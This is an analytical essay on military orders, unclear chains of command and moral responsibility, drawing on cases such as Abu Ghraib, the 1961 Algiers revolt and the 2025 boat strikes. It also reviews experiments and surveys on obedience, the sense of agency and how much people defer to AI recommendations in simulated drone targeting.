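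Unclear command was not enough on its own to produce the abuse at Abu Ghraib. The guards had no training in running a prison, and few if any had access to the Geneva Conventions. One battalion guarded 6,000 to 7,000 prisoners there while another guarded about 100 elsewhere. When the commander of the Abu Ghraib battalion needed a rest, Karpinski sent him to Kuwait for about two weeks and put another battalion's commander in his place, apparently without a written order and without telling the soldiers. In his summary, Taguba held the guards individually responsible for their crimes but listed the unclear command structure, poor training and the command climate among the conditions that made those crimes more likely.

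### Who paid for Abu Ghraib

Courts-martial convicted 11 soldiers, but no officer's conviction survived. Corporal Charles Graner, whom other guards described as the leader on the night shift, claimed that he was following the wishes of military intelligence. The court-martial rejected this and sentenced him to ten years. Private Lynndie England, whom Graner had photographed holding a prisoner on a leash, tried to plead guilty, but VOA reported that a military judge threw out her plea in May 2005. Graner had testified that the leash was a legitimate way to move the prisoner, and England could not plead guilty to something she might have believed was allowed. A later court-martial convicted her and sentenced her to three years.

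The officers fared much better:

| Officer | Position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Karpinski | Commander of the guards' brigade | Demoted to colonel for dereliction of duty and for concealing an arrest for shoplifting |
| Pappas | Commander of the intelligence brigade and, from November, of the base | Reprimanded and fined $8,000 for dereliction of duty, then relieved of command |
| Jordan | Director of the interrogation centre | Convicted of disobeying an order; the army later threw out the conviction |

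The army's reasons for punishing Karpinski did not connect her closely with the abuse. According to the Army Inspector General's *Alleged Improprieties by BG Janis Karpinski*, the evidence supported the charge of dereliction but not the charges that she had disobeyed an order or misled investigators. VOA reported that the army also said that nothing she did or failed to do had contributed specifically to the abuse.

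Pappas received his fine in an administrative proceeding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Abu Ghraib Intelligence Chief Is Reprimanded*. Government Executive's *Army punishes colonel over Iraq prison abuse scandal* (2005) reported that his superiors then relieved him of command. He later received immunity in return for testifying against Lieutenant Colonel Steven Jordan. According to JURIST's *Abu Ghraib intelligence officer reprimanded, spared jail time* (2007), he testified that Jordan had worried about lacking the training and experience to run the interrogation centre. The court-martial acquitted Jordan of charges related to mistreating prisoners and convicted him only of discussing the investigation after a general had told him not to. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Dismissal of Abu Ghraib conviction marks end of case* reported that when the army dismissed that conviction in January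 2008, no officer or civilian leader was likely to face criminal punishment for the abuse. Jordan complained that others who were responsible had escaped prosecution.

The confusion about command did not save the guards from punishment, and it should not have, given what most of them had done. It helped their superiors much more. Karpinski told Taguba that Pappas and Jordan were at fault for the problems because Pappas was in charge of the base, while Pappas had left the prison to a battalion of her brigade. If two commanders can each reasonably believe that the other is supervising the guards, the general who issued the order should answer for the gap in supervision, but the army's inspector general cleared Sanchez in 2005.

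### Rival orders in Algiers

Both brigades at Abu Ghraib served the same government, whereas French soldiers in Algeria in April 1961 had to choose between their government and generals who had rebelled against it.

France had been fighting Algerian nationalists for more than six years. In a referendum that January, about three quarters of voters had backed President Charles de Gaulle's plan to let Algeria decide its own future. Many officers felt that he was abandoning the European settlers and the Algerians who had fought for France. On the night of 21 April, a regiment of Foreign Legion paratroopers seized Algiers for a group of retired generals led by Maurice Challe. They arrested the government's chief representative and its commander in chief. Challe had been commander in chief himself until the previous year, so soldiers in distant garrisons were receiving orders from a familiar general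 while their official commander was a prisoner.

On the evening of 23 April, de Gaulle appeared on television and radio in his old uniform and forbade every soldier to carry out the rebels' orders. He also rejected in advance the excuse that a unit might have to accept their command for local operational reasons. He said that only leaders properly appointed by the state had the right to command, and that the rebels were preventing them from exercising it. Conscripts across Algeria heard him on transistor radios. Many stopped cooperating with officers who supported the revolt, and some obstructed or detained them. Most senior commanders had refused to join Challe or were waiting to see who would win. The revolt had collapsed by the night of 25 April.

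The broadcast worked partly because the legal question was easy. Retired generals have no right to command anyone, and a conscript could see that without understanding the constitution. He did not know which of his officers still served the government or whether the government meant to resist. A soldier who obeyed a rebel colonel on the first morning, believing that the orders came from the usual headquarters, had a reasonable excuse until he heard the president. Hobbes's advice to stay with the side that feeds you would have served the conscripts badly, because the rebels controlled many of their supplies.

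Officers probably found it harder to rely on legality alone because an earlier revolt by settlers and soldiers in Algiers, in May 1958, had helped bring de Gaulle himself back to power. Those who remembered it knew that a successful revolt could lead to a lawful government within weeks.

Two officers who objected to de Gaulle's policy chose differently. Major Hélie Denoix de Saint Marc, who led the paratroopers into Algiers, told his judges that a country may ask a soldier to die but not to break his word. General Henri de Pouilly, who commanded the army in western Algeria, stayed loyal to the government. He later testified that in choosing discipline he had also chosen to share with the French nation the shame of abandoning Algeria. Pouilly thought he had been right to obey de Gaulle but was still answerable for part of the result, which is close to Kutz's view of Jose.

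The courts sentenced Challe and another general, André Zeller, to 15 years in prison each, and Saint Marc to ten. They sentenced two other leaders, Raoul Salan and Edmond Jouhaud, to death in their absence, but France did not execute them after their capture. The army disbanded the paratroopers' regiment. By 1968, all the men who had gone to prison were free.

### Major Hering's question

In 1973, Major Harold Hering was training at an air force base in California to launch nuclear missiles. He had served for about 20 years and had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam. In class he asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles "came from a sane president". The air force removed him from the course.

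Hering's instructors could show him how to authenticate an order. Two officers in each launch centre compare the codes in a message with codes in a locked safe, and they must act together to launch. These checks protect against an impostor and against one officer acting alone, but the crews could not use them to judge the president's state of mind or his reasons. American procedure also gave nobody else a veto, so the crews could not take reassurance from a second person's agreement.

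A board of inquiry recommended discharging Hering for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. The air force held that he had no need to know whether the president's decision was lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, because he was a human being. He wanted to be sure that someone had checked the order, but had not said that he would refuse to launch. He appealed but left the air force in 1975 and became a truck driver. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum made his question widely known in a 1978 *Harper's* article.

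The air force had a serious argument against making launch crews check the president's sanity. Soviet missiles could have destroyed American ones within about half an hour, and crews who stopped to consider his health might have had nothing left to launch. A crew underground could not have judged his sanity anyway. Hering, however, was asking whether anyone checked it. If another official had been required to confirm the order, Hering could have relied on that official much as Jason the jailer relies on a court. Without such an official, the crew could be no more confident in the order than they were in the president.

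James Schlesinger, Richard Nixon's defense secretary, apparently shared the worry. He later said that in the last days of Nixon's presidency in 1974 he had told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House. He had no clear legal power to require this. If a launch order had arrived, his precaution could have turned an authentic order that nobody could question into a dispute between two superiors.

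In November 2017, a Senate committee asked Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the American nuclear forces, what would happen if a commander thought a launch order was illegal. Kehler said he would have told the president he was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen next, Kehler said he did not know. Commanders at his level can at least talk to the president, but the officers who turn the launch keys would learn of the objection only if the order never came.

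### The boat strikes

American forces attacked an alleged drug-smuggling boat in the Caribbean on 2 September 2025 and killed 11 people. By the end of that year they had killed more than 100 people in similar attacks there and in the Pacific. President Trump announced the first strike himself, so nobody involved had reason to doubt who had given the orders. The dispute was about whether he had the power to order the strike.

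His administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, whose members it could therefore kill as enemy fighters. Many legal scholars replied that smuggling drugs is a crime, not an armed attack, and that killing suspects outside an armed conflict is murder. The administration also argued that the strikes were not "hostilities" under the law that limits how long a president may fight without Congress's approval, because the people on the boats could not endanger American forces. The two positions are in tension, since the first treats the crews as fighters in a war and the second relies on their inability to fight back. In October the Senate rejected a resolution to stop the strikes by 51 votes to 48.

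The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the rest of the executive branch, had given the people carrying out the strikes unusual reassurance. It had concluded in a classified opinion that the strikes were lawful and, according to press reports, added that personnel who took part would not be open to prosecution. NBC News reported in November 2025 that the senior lawyer at the military command responsible for the region had disagreed and that officials had overruled him. Admiral Alvin Holsey, who led that command, retired in December, about a year into what is normally a three-year post, and gave no public reason.

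An opinion like this makes it much more reasonable for a drone operator to presume that the order is lawful, and it would make an American prosecution difficult. It does less to reduce the operator's moral responsibility. A promise not to prosecute does not mean that someone else has agreed to answer for the deaths, and an operator who is not cleared to read a classified opinion must trust its conclusion without seeing its reasons. The overruled lawyer's objection would have been important evidence for anyone deciding how far to trust the opinion, but operators may not have known about the objection until it was reported in the news.

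In the first attack, two people survived the first missile and were clinging to the wreck when Admiral Frank Bradley ordered another strike, which killed them. The White House said that he had acted within his authority. Bradley told members of Congress that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not ordered him to leave no survivors. Firing on shipwrecked people is clearly illegal. Whether these men counted as shipwrecked depends partly on whether they could have continued their voyage. But even a soldier who accepted everything the administration had said about the war would have had reason to question this order.

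### A video and its consequences

On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or the intelligence agencies released a video in which they told service members that they could and must refuse illegal orders. They named no particular order. Their statement of the law was mostly uncontroversial, but it did not help a soldier decide whether the boat strikes were illegal. Trump called the video seditious behaviour, punishable by death.

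The Pentagon could act directly against only one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain, because retired officers who draw a pension remain subject to military law. In January 2026, Hegseth formally censured Kelly and began proceedings to reduce his retired rank, which would also have cut his pension. Kelly sued. In February a grand jury declined to indict the lawmakers, and two days later a federal judge, Richard Leon, temporarily blocked the Pentagon from punishing Kelly. Leon found that the Pentagon had probably violated Kelly's freedom of speech, and that the tighter limits on serving soldiers' speech did not extend to a retired officer in Congress. The government said it would appeal.

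The ruling protected Kelly's right to describe the duty to disobey, but not anyone who acted on his description. A serving officer who had made the same video would have had a much weaker case.

Officers need some way to respond to an order that seems wrong but that they cannot confidently call illegal. *The Discipline of Refusal* (Shulkitas, 2026) proposes a response to orders that are lawful but appear to damage the constitution, such as a deployment that a statute's wording permits although lawmakers never intended it. The officer should put the concern in writing to the commander and send a copy to an inspector general, but the authorized decision-maker may still go ahead. Shulkitas calls this "deliberative friction". An officer usually sees only part of a larger pattern, and a written record helps Congress or an inspector general identify that pattern later. Existing law protects service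 members who communicate lawfully with either.

This is a sensible answer to the problem Shulkitas addresses, because it respects civilian control. A written objection also makes the kind of mutual blame that followed Abu Ghraib less likely. But it doesn't suit the boat strikes well, because those orders may be unlawful and people die each time someone carries one out. An officer who records a doubt and then fires makes it easier to hold others to account, but she also leaves proof that she doubted the order.

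Objections also need to reach people who can act on them. *Can We Do This?* (Maurer, 2026) discusses the legal responsibilities of the most senior officers in response to comments by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's principal military adviser. These officers can ask for the legal reasoning behind an operation before it begins. A drone crew that receives the order months later can reasonably expect them to have asked.

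### What investigations leave out

Armies investigate disasters far more often than confusion that ended harmlessly. If a lieutenant calls headquarters, confirms that her new captain really is in command, and holds her fire until someone has checked the building, nobody writes a report. Case reports therefore cannot show how often unclear command leads to wrongdoing.

Suppose 200 units guard prisoners and half have an unclear chain of command. If guards commit abuse in 10 units of each kind, investigators who study the 20 scandals will find unclear command in half. They may well list it as a cause, although abuse is just as common where command is clear. To find out whether unclear command makes a difference, they would also have to study the 180 units without a scandal. Taguba's praise for the well-run battalions is valuable because it offers a small part of this comparison, but he mentioned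 them in passing and did not select them to test the effect of unclear command.

Much of the evidence about what soldiers knew also comes from people with something to lose. Davis could reduce his blame by saying that intelligence staff had approved, and the interrogators could reduce theirs by denying it. In the Algiers case, the winning side ran the trials. If Challe had succeeded, the official record might have described the conscripts who defied him as mutineers.

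## Experiments on people acting under orders or on AI advice

Experimenters can study the effect of orders on a small scale by giving some people orders and letting others choose freely. They cannot rerun Abu Ghraib with a clearer chain of command to see whether the guards would have behaved better. They also cannot let anyone come to serious harm, so they use electric shocks, small payments and simulated drones.

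### Milgram and his critics

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter tell volunteers to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The man was an accomplice and the shocks were fake, but 65% of the volunteers continued to the highest level. *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) describes another version in which somebody else gave the shocks while the volunteer went along with it, and the figure rose to 92.5%.

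Milgram thought that these people had come to see themselves as the experimenter's instruments and no longer felt responsible for what they did. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that they continued because they believed in the research. They point out that volunteers tended to refuse when the experimenter told them they had no choice. Other critics doubt that the volunteers were fooled. According to Milgram's records, in most versions of the experiment, people who fully believed the shocks were painful gave weaker ones on average.

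Milgram thought his volunteers left the purpose of the experiment to someone else, much as soldiers are supposed to do under the traditional division. Haslam and Reicher argue that the volunteers had adopted that purpose, in which case they could hardly say afterwards that only the experimenter was responsible for it. Both explanations are consistent with the number of people who obeyed, so later researchers have tried to measure what people feel while they obey.

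### Timing the sense of agency

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing an action and its effects. Researchers can ask people about it, but the answers may reflect what people think they ought to feel, so psychologists also use an indirect measure. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the delay. People estimate a shorter delay when they press the key voluntarily than when a magnetic pulse to the brain makes their finger move. Researchers call this effect intentional binding and treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

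Caspar and colleagues used this measure with 36 young women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. Each woman began with €20, and each condition had 60 trials. In the free condition, the commander watched while the agent decided on each trial whether to give the victim a painful shock. The agent earned €0.05 for each shock. In the other condition, the commander stood beside the agent and told her on each trial whether to give a shock, and both of them earned €0.05 if she did. The agent and the commander separately estimated the delay between the key press and the tone.

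Agents' estimates averaged 437 milliseconds when they chose freely and 487 when they obeyed. Shorter estimates indicate a stronger sense of agency, so orders seem to have weakened it. Commanders' estimates were almost identical whether they gave the orders (477 milliseconds) or only watched (475), so on this measure they did not gain the agency that their agents lost.

The women's own ratings do not fit this result. They rated their responsibility at 89% as free agents, 41% as agents under orders and 81.5% as commanders. Caspar and colleagues suspect that the commanders knew they should feel responsible and answered accordingly.

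In a second experiment, with 33 women, the commander gave orders by pressing a key, and in the free condition the agent saw the order but could ignore it. Agents' responsibility ratings fell from 83% when they were free to 37% when they had to obey, while commanders' ratings rose from 42% to 90%. The two ratings add up to 125% in the free condition and 127% under orders, so by the women's own account, commanders gained about as much responsibility as agents lost. The women may have been trying to be consistent, since each of them rated both roles in the same questionnaire. The commanders' time estimates again showed no gain.

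Agents under orders still felt 37% responsible on average. They do not seem to have thought that an order relieved them of all responsibility, although the same average could also come from a few women who felt fully responsible and many who felt very little.

Weaker agency did not reliably make people harsher either. In the first experiment, commanders ordered slightly more shocks than free agents gave, 31.6 out of 60 against 29.2. In the second, commanders ordered 31.3, while free agents gave 36.3. Caspar and colleagues guess that free agents gave more shocks in the second experiment because the victim could no longer tell who had made the decision. If so, people in an unclear chain of command might be tempted to do more harm because their choices are hidden, as well as because they are confused.

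### Orders that nobody had chosen

The second experiment also included a condition that resembles the lieutenant's problem. A computer scrambled the commander's choices, so the order on the agent's screen matched the commander's choice only half the time. Everyone knew about the scrambling, and the agent still had to obey whatever order appeared.

The commanders felt less responsible for these orders, and their average rating fell from 90% to 64%. But the agents did not feel more responsible as a result. Their rating was 36%, practically the same as the 37% they gave for genuine orders, and their time estimates did not change either. The two ratings added up to 100%, compared with 127% for genuine orders.

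A person who carries out an order has less reason to think that someone else will answer for it if nobody with authority decided on it. The agents' feelings did not reflect this. The result suggests that people who obey may not feel any different when there is no real decision behind the order, but it would be rash to expect the same of soldiers, who may face a court and may kill people by obeying.

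### Rank, training and the person giving the order

Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, used the method at the Royal Military Academy of Belgium. They compared 40 first-year officer cadets with 40 civilian students, all men, who worked in pairs and took turns as agent and victim. An experimenter now gave the orders. He was a senior captain in uniform for about half of each group and a scientist in civilian clothes for the rest.

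The civilians showed the usual weaker sense of agency under orders. They averaged −0.17 when they chose freely and 0.11 under orders, on a standardised scale where lower numbers mean a stronger sense of agency. The junior cadets' estimates did not differ reliably between the two conditions. They averaged −0.03 when they chose freely, which suggests that they had less sense of agency than the civilians even without orders.

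It made no difference in either group whether the officer or the civilian gave the orders. In the 2018 experiments, orders also weakened agency, even though they came from another volunteer who had no authority beyond her role that day. Being told what to do therefore seems to weaken the sense of agency whether or not the other person has the right to give orders. This evidence is limited because both experimenters were plainly in charge of the session and no participant had a reason to doubt their authority. With a group of this size, the study could also have missed a small difference.

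A second study compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets with about five years of officer training, and 27 privates who had served for a similar time. Like the civilians, the senior cadets had a stronger sense of agency when they were free than when they obeyed. The junior cadets and the privates showed no such difference. The researchers also recorded the brain's response to the tone, as a sign of how much people were processing the results of their actions. This response was strong in the senior cadets and weak in the privates, whether or not they were acting under orders.

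Caspar and colleagues suggest that officer training, which teaches people to answer for their decisions, may restore a sense of agency that life as a subordinate weakens. The evidence for this is fairly thin. They tested different people at each stage instead of following the same people through training. When choosing freely, the senior cadets had a reliably stronger sense of agency than the privates, but not than the junior cadets. Senior cadets also have university degrees, while privates need only an elementary school certificate. The cadets who stayed in the academy had shown a weaker sense of agency than those who left, which counts against the explanation that only cadets with a strong one last until the senior years.

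Almost nobody disobeyed in these studies, so they cannot show whether a stronger sense of agency helps soldiers refuse. Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, encouraged refusal by telling participants in a brain scanner that they did not have to follow instructions. In each of two rounds, the experimenter told them to give 80 shocks and to withhold 40. The 53 officer cadets refused less often than the 56 civilians. When the cadets refused to hurt the victim, their time estimates suggested a weaker sense of agency than the civilians'.

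Both groups earned €0.05 for each shock, but the cadets could not accept money during working hours, so they gave it to a charity of their choice. A cadet who obeyed an order to give a shock was therefore also raising money for charity, which may explain some of the obedience. Also, a person who refuses after the experimenter has said that refusal is fine risks much less than a soldier who refuses an order.

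### Passing an order on

Many officers pass on decisions that they neither make nor carry out, such as a captain who reads a lieutenant a list of targets from headquarters. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, had participants either decide whether a victim should get a shock or pass on the experimenter's decision. Another person then pressed the button, or a machine did in some of the trials where participants made the decision themselves.

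In the first of two studies, the researchers scanned participants' brains and obtained usable scans from 23 people. As participants watched the victim's hand twitch, activity in regions associated with empathy was equally low in commanders and intermediaries, and lower than in an earlier study of people who had given the shocks themselves. The second study used time estimates to measure participants' sense of agency and found no difference between commanders and intermediaries, whether a human or a robot carried out the order.

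Caspar, Rovai and colleagues (2025) tested civilians and officer cadets as both agents and commanders, and found that following orders weakened the sense of agency in both roles. If commanders feel less agency when they must order a shock than when they choose to, it is hard to see why intermediaries did not differ from free commanders in the 2022 results. The 2025 study also found no reliable difference between cadets and civilians in the brain activity linked to agency, which is a reason to be cautious about the idea that military life changes that activity.

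If the 2022 result is right, a captain who chose the building and a captain who only read out its name would feel much the same about the choice, but they would not be equally responsible for it.

### Drone operators with AI support

Unlike an order, a recommendation from software leaves the person receiving it free to ignore it. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) tested the effects of such recommendations on 31 Belgian cadets who played drone operators. The cadets saw a grid showing groups of ten allied soldiers and sometimes one enemy. The enemy would kill five allies if left alone, but attacking him might kill allies nearby. When one group faced a 40% risk, an attack would kill four allies on average, so attacking would lead to fewer allied deaths. When two groups each faced a 30% risk, an attack would kill six on average, so holding fire was better.

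The cadets worked with three levels of support: a basic visual aid, a gauge that showed the overall risk to allies, and a system that recommended whether to attack. After each block they rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100. The average was 84 with the basic aid, 72 with the gauge and 59 with the recommendation, although the gap between the last two was not statistically reliable.

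Their decisions hardly changed. Across all trials, they chose the option with the lowest expected losses 94% of the time with the basic aid and 96% with the recommendation, and the level of support had no clear effect on how often they attacked. They felt noticeably less responsible, although most of them would apparently have made the same decisions anyway.

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), by the same team (Salatino, Prével and colleagues), cadets decided whether to attack, either without AI or with advice from an aggressive or a conservative AI. This time the AI influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they felt less responsible when working with either version.

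The time estimates from the two studies conflict. In the 2023 pilot, estimates averaged about 381 milliseconds for difficult decisions and 353 for easy ones with no risk to allies, which would mean that difficult decisions weakened the sense of agency, whereas in the 2025 study they strengthened it. The pilot also found no effect of AI support on these estimates, although earlier work with flight simulators had found that automation weakened agency. Because the results are unsettled, it would be unwise to draw conclusions about a soldier's state of mind from a difference of about 30 milliseconds.

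The lower ratings of responsibility are more consistent. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, and the risks now included civilians and buildings. They rated their responsibility at an average of 75 without AI and 69 with it, on the same scale from −100 to 100. Time pressure had a smaller effect, with average ratings of 71 at 4 seconds and 73 at 15.

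Converting all these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 makes them easier to compare.

| Experiment | Without orders or AI advice | With orders or AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Caspar and colleagues, first experiment | 89 | 41 (orders) |
| Caspar and colleagues, second experiment | 83 | 37 (orders) |
| Salatino and colleagues, pilot | 92 | 79 (AI recommendation) |
| Salatino and colleagues, time pressure | 88 | 85 (AI recommendation) |

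Orders reduced felt responsibility by roughly half, and AI advice reduced it by 3 to 13 points. The comparison is rough because people may use the two scales differently, and because shocking a woman across the table is very different from removing dots on a screen. Still, a smaller drop with AI advice makes sense, since the drone operators could always reject it. If AI advice ever acquires the force of orders, as Sparrow and Henschke expect, operators' responsibility ratings might fall much further.

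### Following bad advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, is most harmful when the machine is wrong. Salatino and colleagues describe two earlier experiments on how time pressure affects it. Rieger and Manzey gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. People with less time did worse with or without software, and those with software accepted many incorrect recommendations. Tatasciore and Loft had people assign uncrewed vehicles to missions, and those who had 12 seconds missed more of the software's mistakes than those who had 25.

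In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave participants worthless advice from a robot. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images for less than a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that its advice was random.

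| | Laboratory experiment (135 people) | Online experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot disagreed in half the trials. In the other half, participants almost never changed their answers. If they were as accurate as usual in those trials, their overall accuracy fell from 72% to about 63% in the laboratory and from 65% to about 53% online, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

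The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed 68% of their answers when a humanoid that talked and gestured disagreed with them, and 65% when the disagreement came as text from a plain machine. Their opinion of the robot's intelligence mattered more, and those who thought it more intelligent deferred to it more. On a five-point scale, participants rated its ability at the task at 3.8 and their own at 2.9.

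Participants who were unsure what they had seen, and believed the robot was more accurate than they were, had a good reason to change their answers. Their mistake was to believe in the robot's ability without evidence, since nobody told them during the task which answers had been right. A soldier who knew the software's record in similar places would be in a much better position to decide whether to trust it. Participants changed their answers a little less often when they first thought they had seen civilians.

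These people were students and members of the public, and Holbrook and colleagues say that the task was not a model of how armies identify targets. But trained personnel can make similar mistakes. In *Split-Second Decisions*, cadets and officers played drone operators with an AI system that was sometimes obviously wrong, and they still followed some of its wrong and morally questionable recommendations. The researchers expected time pressure to make them do so more often, but it did not, perhaps because an obvious error takes less time to notice than a knife in an X-ray.

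The participants again felt less responsible when working with AI, especially under time pressure, but they seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI was wrong. This is somewhat reassuring, because that is when a person most needs to take charge.

The morally difficult scenarios also suggest that decisions in such a task may differ greatly from real judgement. According to the supplement to *Split-Second Decisions*, five experienced officers who helped select these scenarios chose to attack only 20% of the time. In the other time-pressure study, participants attacked in 60% of the difficult trials. If the two studies' scenarios were comparable, people playing a drone operator were much more willing to fire than the officers were.

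### Advice about whose lives to save

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied advice on a question of values, whereas the robot in Holbrook's experiments advised on a question of fact. The participants also knew their adviser well. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an assistant that gathered intelligence and helped to check targets. The assistant was a talking robot for 41 cadets and a human for the other 21.

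At the end, each cadet faced an imaginary war and chose among five options. These ranged from the death of all the soldiers and no civilians (6 million deaths) to the death of all the civilians and no soldiers (4 million deaths). The assistant first recommended minimizing total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians. After this advice, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant (49%) and 10 of the 21 with a human assistant (48%) changed their answers.

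The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimize civilian deaths. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their first answer. Overall, the final answers protected civilians slightly more than the first ones. The study had no group without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds simply because the researchers asked again and drew their attention to the totals.

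Cadets advised by a robot often said that they distrusted its moral judgement. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Yet the robot swayed about as many people as the human did. At most 8% of the explanations at either stage included anything like "I was following orders". The cadets cited the number of deaths, or said that soldiers had accepted risks that civilians had not.

This advice made the cadets give more weight to considerations they already had. That is almost the reverse of an order, which on Renzo's account requires a soldier to leave some considerations out of her decision. A cadet who switches to an option because it kills fewer people has made that reason her own, and cannot easily say that the robot decided for her. But her willingness to switch back a few minutes later suggests she did not hold the reason very firmly.

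### Feeling less responsible and being less responsible

The comparison between senior cadets and privates is a good reason to doubt that these findings show orders and software reduce a person's responsibility. Suppose a senior cadet and a private each freely choose to give someone a painful shock for five cents, and both know how much it hurts. They are equally responsible, but the private has less sense of agency, judging by the time estimates. If that made him less responsible, an army could reduce its soldiers' guilt for what they freely choose to do just by getting them used to obeying.

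The two measures also disagree too much for both to track responsibility. In the 2018 experiments, commanders said they felt highly responsible, but their time estimates showed no more agency than when they were only watching. If the time estimates measured responsibility, neither the woman who chose and ordered a shock nor the woman who pressed the key to give it would be fully responsible. *Rethinking personhood and agency*, a 2026 article, makes the general point that people can fail to feel in control even when they play a central causal role.

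The ratings are harder to dismiss, because an agent who rates her responsibility at 41% may be making a judgement rather than reporting a sensation, and her judgement could be correct. The commander chose the shock, and the victim had agreed to take part and would have her own turn as commander. If the agent is right, these facts reduce her responsibility, and they would do so whatever rating she gave. But agents gave themselves the same rating when the order was scrambled so that the commander's choice had no effect on it, which suggests that people do not weigh such facts very carefully.

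A weaker feeling could still affect blame if orders make people pay less attention to the results of their actions, as the weaker brain responses suggest. A soldier might then miss something she would otherwise have noticed, and this could be part of an excuse if she could not help it. The excuse would be weak in these experiments because the agents knew exactly what each key did.

Feeling less responsible may also affect how careful people are. The Australian Army Research Centre describes the worry that soldiers who can blame a machine for mistakes will take less trouble to avoid them. The evidence is mixed, since the cadets in the 2023 pilot felt less responsible but decided just as well. Commanders who know their soldiers may feel less responsible should still allow for it, for example by having them record their own assessment of a target before seeing the software's.

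Soldiers can allow for this effect too. A driver who knows that he underestimates his speed after hours on a motorway should check the speedometer. If the lieutenant knows that an order will probably make firing on the building feel less like her own act, she has a similar reason to check again who is inside.

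## Surveys of soldiers and the public on orders and blame

In a survey, researchers can ask soldiers about far worse orders than they could give in an experiment, such as an order to shoot civilians, though respondents risk nothing by how they answer.

### Which orders American troops say they would refuse

The Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty American service members in June 2025. *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025), an article by the researchers in Air Force Times, reports that 9% said they would "obey any order", 9% did not know and 2% had no comment. UMass Amherst (2025) described the remaining 80% as understanding their duty to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even against orders.

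The troops also described unlawful orders in their own words. About 25% wrote about orders that were obviously wrong, criminal or unconstitutional, and another 8% about immoral ones. Just over 40% gave specific examples, most commonly harming civilians (26%). Other examples included torturing prisoners and harming American troops, and one respondent mentioned using the military to carry out deportations. More troops appealed to international law than to American law, and a few expected new American laws to permit illegal orders.

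Nearly all these examples concern what an order commands. They say little about the lieutenant's doubt over who is giving the order.

Many troops who recognised a duty to disobey unlawful orders still said they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city. Among troops asked about the bombing order first, 69% said they would obey it, compared with 56% of those who had first commented on the duty. If 80% of this second group recognised the duty, at least 36% of the group both recognised it and said they would obey the order (80 + 56 − 100). Some of them may have believed the order was lawful, while others may have expected to obey it even though they thought it unlawful.

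A few minutes' thought about the law seems to have made a considerable difference. Reminding troops that shooting civilians violates international law also raised their willingness to disobey by 8 percentage points. But people who have just explained why soldiers must refuse illegal orders may want to sound consistent, and they might still obey if a real superior were waiting for an answer.

Depending on the order, between a third and a half of the troops said they would refuse to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or bomb a city. Some would confront their superiors. Others would ask questions, create a diversion, desert or fall "violently ill". The researchers cite the criminologist Eva Whitehead, who studied real cases and found that even indirect disobedience can give other soldiers courage, but that open refusal is the most effective.

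Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, is quoted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders* as calling it "a murkier question" whether the troops would actually disobey. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* supports her caution. In its laboratory experiment, volunteers disobeyed more often the more immoral they thought it was to shock their partner, but they did not always refuse when they thought it was immoral. Surveys could also err in the other direction, since some people who say they would bomb a city might balk at doing it.

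Opinions about authority can also change quickly. The lab found that military-trained Americans' support for the president's sole control of nuclear weapons, the arrangement that worried Major Hering, fell by 10 percentage points during a crisis over Iran (UMass Amherst, *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans' Support of President's Sole Authority*).

### Senior officers and orders that are lawful but wrong

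Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation?* describes an anonymous survey of 221 officers at American war colleges, which train most future generals and admirals. The survey ran from August 2020 to May 2021. Just over 87% of the officers thought that top commanders could sometimes disobey a lawful but immoral or unwise order from civilian leaders and still be loyal to a higher good, so most of them reject the idea that elected leaders have a "right to be wrong".

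The survey then asked how likely they would be to resign in protest if civilian leaders rejected their advice and gave various orders.

| Order | Likely or very likely to resign |
|---|---|
| Use the military to support one faction during civil unrest | 55% |
| Target the families of suspected terrorists in war zones | 52% |
| Intern citizens who came from "high-threat countries" | 43% |
| Help with interrogations that resemble torture | 39% |
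| Fight an unnecessary war with unachievable aims | 36% |

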